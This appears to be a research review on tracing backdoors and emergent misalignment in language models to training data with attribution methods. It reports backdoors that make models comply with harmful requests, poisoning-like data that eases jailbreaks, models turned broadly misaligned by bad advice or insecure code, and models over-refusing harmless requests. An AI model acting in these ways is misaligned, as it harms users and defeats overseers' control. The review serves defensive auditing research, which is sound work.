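An auditor who wants to remove a group of documents must first recognise it. In the experiments on grammar and facts, researchers did this by writing rules by hand or matching names. Neither method would help with an inductive backdoor if its training examples all look harmless, or with a dataset in which every example looks equally bad.

### Triggers that the model works out for itself

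Mahmoud and colleagues tested an inductive backdoor, where the model generalises to the trigger, as part of a larger study of ordinary backdoors. In that study, they gave a clean model and a backdoored copy the same prompts, all containing the trigger, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differed most. In Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that differed most for at least two of three backdoors. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, one locked it behind a password, and one made it print a fixed message.

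The same features often controlled backdoors other than those the researchers had used to find them. Suppressing one feature reduced success by 96 percent for a backdoor that made the model misjudge a text's sentiment, and by 79 percent for one that made it give unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country. Mahmoud and colleagues think these features act as a general switch into whatever mode the attacker has chosen.

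For the inductive backdoor, however, the shared features did not activate strongly, and suppressing them did not reliably reduce the behaviour. Only two features consistently controlled it, and both were specific to the country the model's answers favoured and to its language. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that inductive backdoors are a separate class of misalignment, in which the model acquires a narrow bias about one subject instead of a general switch.

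That conclusion rests on one backdoor in one model, and the researchers give no figures for it. The shared features also had weaker effects on a backdoor that the researchers had inserted by editing the model's weights, so the features can fail for other reasons. The study also did not include an ordinary backdoor about the same country. Such a backdoor might have used the same two features, and the difference would then come from the subject, not from how the model learned the behaviour.

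If the conclusion holds, an auditor could not use a direction that represents backdoors in general to trace an inductive backdoor. The two specialised features might work as targets for attribution, but the researchers found features by running prompts that contained the trigger, and an auditor may not know the trigger.

Even with the right target, some influence scores could mislead. In the hypothetical example from the start, answers grow curter from Monday to Friday, and the model then insults someone on a Saturday. Training on another polite Monday answer would probably make an insult less likely, so that answer's score would be negative. But the model needs the contrast between Monday and Friday to learn that its tone should depend on the day. If a developer kept only the Friday examples, the model might be curt all week. An auditor should therefore trace the difference between the Saturday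 answer and an answer on another day, rather than the insult alone.

No one seems to have published an attribution study of an inductive backdoor, so this prediction is untested. *Concept Influence* traced an ordinary backdoor, not an inductive one.

Developers can also create triggers by accident. In inoculation prompting, they instruct the model during training to show the bad behaviour in the data, then drop the instruction afterwards. Because the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, the model is less likely to learn it as a general behaviour. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found that prompts resembling the instruction could bring the behaviour back, including prompts that negated the instruction. An auditor could not explain such a backdoor from the documents alone, because the same documents without the instruction would have made the model misbehave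 more generally. The auditor would also need a record of the prompts used in training.

Riché and colleagues instead attach a removable set of weights that already produces the bad behaviour, train the model with it in place, and then discard it. In its basic form, this method left fewer and weaker accidental backdoors. In one experiment, the training answers were in French written in a cipher, and the removable weights were meant to absorb the cipher. The resulting models could answer in plain French, although the fine-tuning data contained no plain French words. Searching that data for the words in the models' answers would therefore have found nothing.

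### Which bad advice matters most

Emergent misalignment is the closest case to inductive backdoors that has attribution data. In both, training on a narrow dataset produces behaviour that none of its examples shows. But the examples that cause emergent misalignment are often visibly bad, so a reviewer could reject the whole dataset without attribution. It also usually has no trigger, so an auditor can collect harmful answers by asking ordinary questions.

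Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, asked whether all bad examples contribute equally. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B separately on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education, using 5,900 examples from each. They asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out a pan of burning oil. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 9, and the researchers counted scores below 3 as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95 percent of the answers were acceptable. After fine-tuning on career advice, about 45 percent were misaligned.

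To trace this behaviour, they compared the model's better and worse answers to the same question. Each answer counted for or against a training example depending on how far its score was above or below the average for that question. This cancels out what the answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, and leaves what separates the harmful answers from the rest. They calculated influence with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model 12 times for each experiment, varying the starting parameters and the order of the data.

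Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it from about 45 to 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The researchers also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text. Removing those it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47 percent.

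The scores were also informative in the middle of the ranking. When the researchers split the examples into ten equal groups by predicted influence and trained a model on each, the more influential groups generally produced more misalignment. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points below it.

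In one of the most influential examples, a mobile developer wanted to move into scientific research, and the advice was to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. In one of the least influential, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asked for an advanced course, and the advice was to take a beginners' course. Influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong. But when Paulo and colleagues chose examples by these qualities, the misalignment rate changed less than when they used influence scores. They have no convincing explanation for what makes an example influential.

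Some examples may teach the narrow task better than others. After training on only the least influential fifth of the examples, the model gave bad advice on the original topic just under 80 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent after training on all of them. Part of the gap in general misalignment may therefore reflect how well the model learned the narrow task.

The ranking also depended on the model. Paulo and colleagues repeated the analysis with ten models from the Qwen and Llama families, using plain gradient similarity because it was faster. For car advice, scores from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education some correlations were negative. Scores from two runs of the same model with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores usually had a smaller effect than filtering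 it with OLMo's own. An auditor who studies a substitute model may therefore find the wrong examples, even if both models become misaligned on the same data.

### When almost any sample is enough

Training on a random 5 percent of the career advice, or about 295 examples, produced roughly the same misalignment rate as training on all of it. Depending on which 5 percent was chosen, the rate ranged from about 20 percent to as much as 60 percent.

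The full dataset can be split into 20 random, non-overlapping groups of 295 examples, each of which would probably be enough to produce the behaviour. This explains why removing the most influential fifth achieved so little, since 4,720 examples remained, 16 times as many as needed.

The contributing documents therefore include nearly the whole dataset. Training once on 1 percent of it, or 59 examples, did not cause substantial misalignment, so a developer who wanted to be safe might have to delete all but a few dozen examples. Even that limit depends on how long the model is trained. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the original number of training steps, the most influential 1 percent restored most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1 percent hardly increased it.

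A full list of sources is therefore easy to produce in this case, but an auditor would learn little more from it than from the name of the dataset. The list is still useful if the whole dataset is bad, because the developer can delete the dataset. But the examples behind an inductive backdoor might be training data that the developer wants to keep. The developer would then need to know the smallest change to the data that breaks the pattern. Individual influence scores cannot identify that change, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture interactions between examples.

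Their results suggest that the examples interact. Training on only the least influential fifth still produced a misaligned model, yet removing that fifth from the full dataset made misalignment worse. Milder bad advice seems to cause harm by itself but dilute the effect of stronger bad advice. A single score cannot represent its contribution, which can be positive or negative depending on the rest of the training data.

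### When targeted removal does no better than random

A less encouraging result comes from Rosser and Lee, who posted a report on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in July 2026. They first checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method had to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining:

| Method of choosing | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
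|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Linear probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC barely beat random removal. The method that compared activations removed fewer of the bad examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment much more, so the reduction depends on more than the number of bad examples removed. The judge missed 163 bad examples, but they apparently had no effect among 5,837 harmless ones.

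The judge did so well because risky financial advice is easy to recognise. If each example of an inductive backdoor looks harmless, a judge that checks them one at a time would have no reason to flag any of them.

EK-FAC did better when Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. A model trained on only the least influential fifth of the examples showed no misalignment, and 96 percent of the examples that EK-FAC placed in the top and bottom fifths had the expected label. The results may differ because Rosser and Lee removed half of the data, which requires the ranking to be accurate in the middle as well as at the ends. Contrasting good answers with bad ones may also have given Paulo and colleagues a clearer target.

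Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviours that a model acquires when developers train it to act as an assistant. These included using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had not yet had this training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 documents, a 1 percent sample of the usual data. For each behaviour, they ranked the documents with several attribution methods and retrained the model without the top 10 or 25 percent.

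For most behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal. Removing 10 percent of all documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less, even though only about 0.2 percent of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting the bold markers from every training document did not reduce the share of answers with bold text either. Filtering with a probe did seem to remove the model's references to ethical frameworks, but that model had largely failed to become an assistant.

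Refusal was the exception. Removing the documents that a probe or a judge selected reduced it. Training a model only on coding problems did not make it refuse more, but refusal returned when the researchers added the selected documents to those problems.

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the other behaviours. Each document might contribute a little, so that removing any set of this size makes little difference. Or the model might have learned the behaviours earlier, as parts of an assistant persona that fine-tuning only brings out. They favour the second explanation because training on coding or reasoning problems alone also produced the behaviours, though some more weakly. OLMo's earlier training had also included instruction data, some of which developers reused in the fine-tuning set.

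If they are right, the model learned to present both sides from documents in its earlier training data, so the attribution methods could not have found those documents by ranking the fine-tuning set. To check, Rosser and Lee repeated the experiment for two behaviours, starting from a still earlier version of the model. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but they still found the effect surprisingly small.

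The two explanations are hard to separate because fine-tuning changed many things at once. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a usable answer only 14.5 percent of the time, so a behaviour could seem new just because the model had started answering questions. The researchers' low-cost version still gave usable answers only 49 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the published OLMo model. The report is therefore better evidence that filtering a fine-tuning set may fail than that attribution fails whenever the sources are in the set.

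### Rewriting the examples instead of removing them

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for negative results like these. An attribution method may find the right examples, but deleting them or giving them extra weight may be a poor way to change the model. Luo and colleagues tested this mainly on abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

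They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, then selected 2.5 percent of the examples from each end of the ranking. One example that EK-FAC scored as encouraging abstention asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declined to give one. An example at the other end asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them anyway. Luo and colleagues retrained each model after making one of these changes to the selected examples:

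- deleting them
- doubling their weight
- replacing their responses with ones that declined to answer
- replacing their responses with ones that encouraged answering

They made the same changes to random examples as a control and kept the order of the data fixed.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those the scores predicted. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the responses consistently changed abstention in the intended direction, and rewriting influential examples had a larger and more lasting effect than rewriting random ones.

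The advantage over random examples was less consistent for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. On one set of requests, the unmodified model had a safety score of 0.79. Deleting the selected examples from either end of the ranking lowered it only to 0.78. Rewriting the responses in the examples that most encouraged refusal, so that they declined the requests, raised the score to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for random examples. But when the new responses encouraged the model to comply, the score fell to 0.33 for the influential examples and 0.35 for random ones. Rewriting responses to encourage refusal also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

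These results are more useful to a developer who wants to change a behaviour than to an auditor who wants to know where it came from. A rewritten example is new training data, so its effect shows what the model learns from the new response, not what it learned from the old one. Some of the rewritten examples had originally worked against abstention, so they could hardly have been its source. Redundancy may explain why deletion and rewriting have different effects. When a developer deletes an example, the model still learns the same behaviour from similar ones, whereas rewriting the example trains the model towards the opposite behaviour.

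Rewriting also requires the developer to know the opposite behaviour. Luo and colleagues say their method suits behaviours with a clear opposite, such as answering and declining to answer. They did not test it on backdoors or emergent misalignment. For an inductive backdoor, a developer who does not know the pattern would not know what to write, and could not tell from a harmless-looking response.

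### Tracing harm to data that looks harmless

Insecure code is closer to an inductive backdoor than bad advice is, because it contains nothing openly malicious and can look much like secure code. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients connect such code to the harmful answers a model gives on other subjects after training on it. They took 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and collected harmful answers from two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure code. They scored each example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of those answers.

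In the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figure was only 60.4 percent. Before fine-tuning on the insecure code, the figures were 43.1 percent for Mistral and 55.2 percent for Qwen. The connection therefore seems to appear only after the model becomes misaligned, so an auditor could not have used it to screen the data beforehand.

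The scores could also fail when the harmful answers came from a different model. Mistral still did well with Qwen's answers, at 83.2 percent, but Qwen fell to 24.7 percent with Mistral's, so it usually ranked secure code above insecure code. To trace an inductive backdoor this way, an auditor would probably need harmful answers from the affected model itself, and would have to find the trigger to get them.

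Reddy and colleagues did not retrain the model with any of the code removed, so this experiment shows only that the scores can separate the two kinds of example. They did run a retraining test on a related problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning data makes a model easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests. They cite He, Xia and Henderson, who used gradients to pick 100 harmless-looking examples. Fine-tuning on those examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70 percent, compared with 13 percent for 100 random ones. Many of the selected examples were lists or math questions.

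For their own test, Reddy and colleagues used Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. To save computation, they calculated gradients in only the last four blocks of a small Qwen model. They removed the 20 percent of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of a collection of unsafe responses, and trained three other models on the rest. They then attacked each model with harmful requests that included a string of characters optimised to make it comply. The attack on Qwen 3 1.7B succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 47.7 percent after training on the full dataset and 47.3 percent when a language model had read the examples and chosen which to remove. The Llama and OLMo models showed similar improvements. Gradient filtering also worked better than removing examples at random.

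This is the best evidence so far that gradients can find harmful influence in data that looks harmless. In one group of math examples, the removed documents were more likely to contain error messages from failed Python code, which a reviewer would have had no reason to suspect. Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive, because the team did not retrain the model with only the error messages removed.

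The filter still left much of the problem in place. With Llama 3.2 1B, the attack succeeded 38 percent of the time with no data removed, 34 percent with 10 percent removed and 30 percent with 20 percent removed, but the rate rose to 39 percent with 40 percent removed. The researchers suggest that the largest removal took out examples that had been helping to keep the model safe. A developer therefore could not have fixed the model by removing examples further down the ranking.
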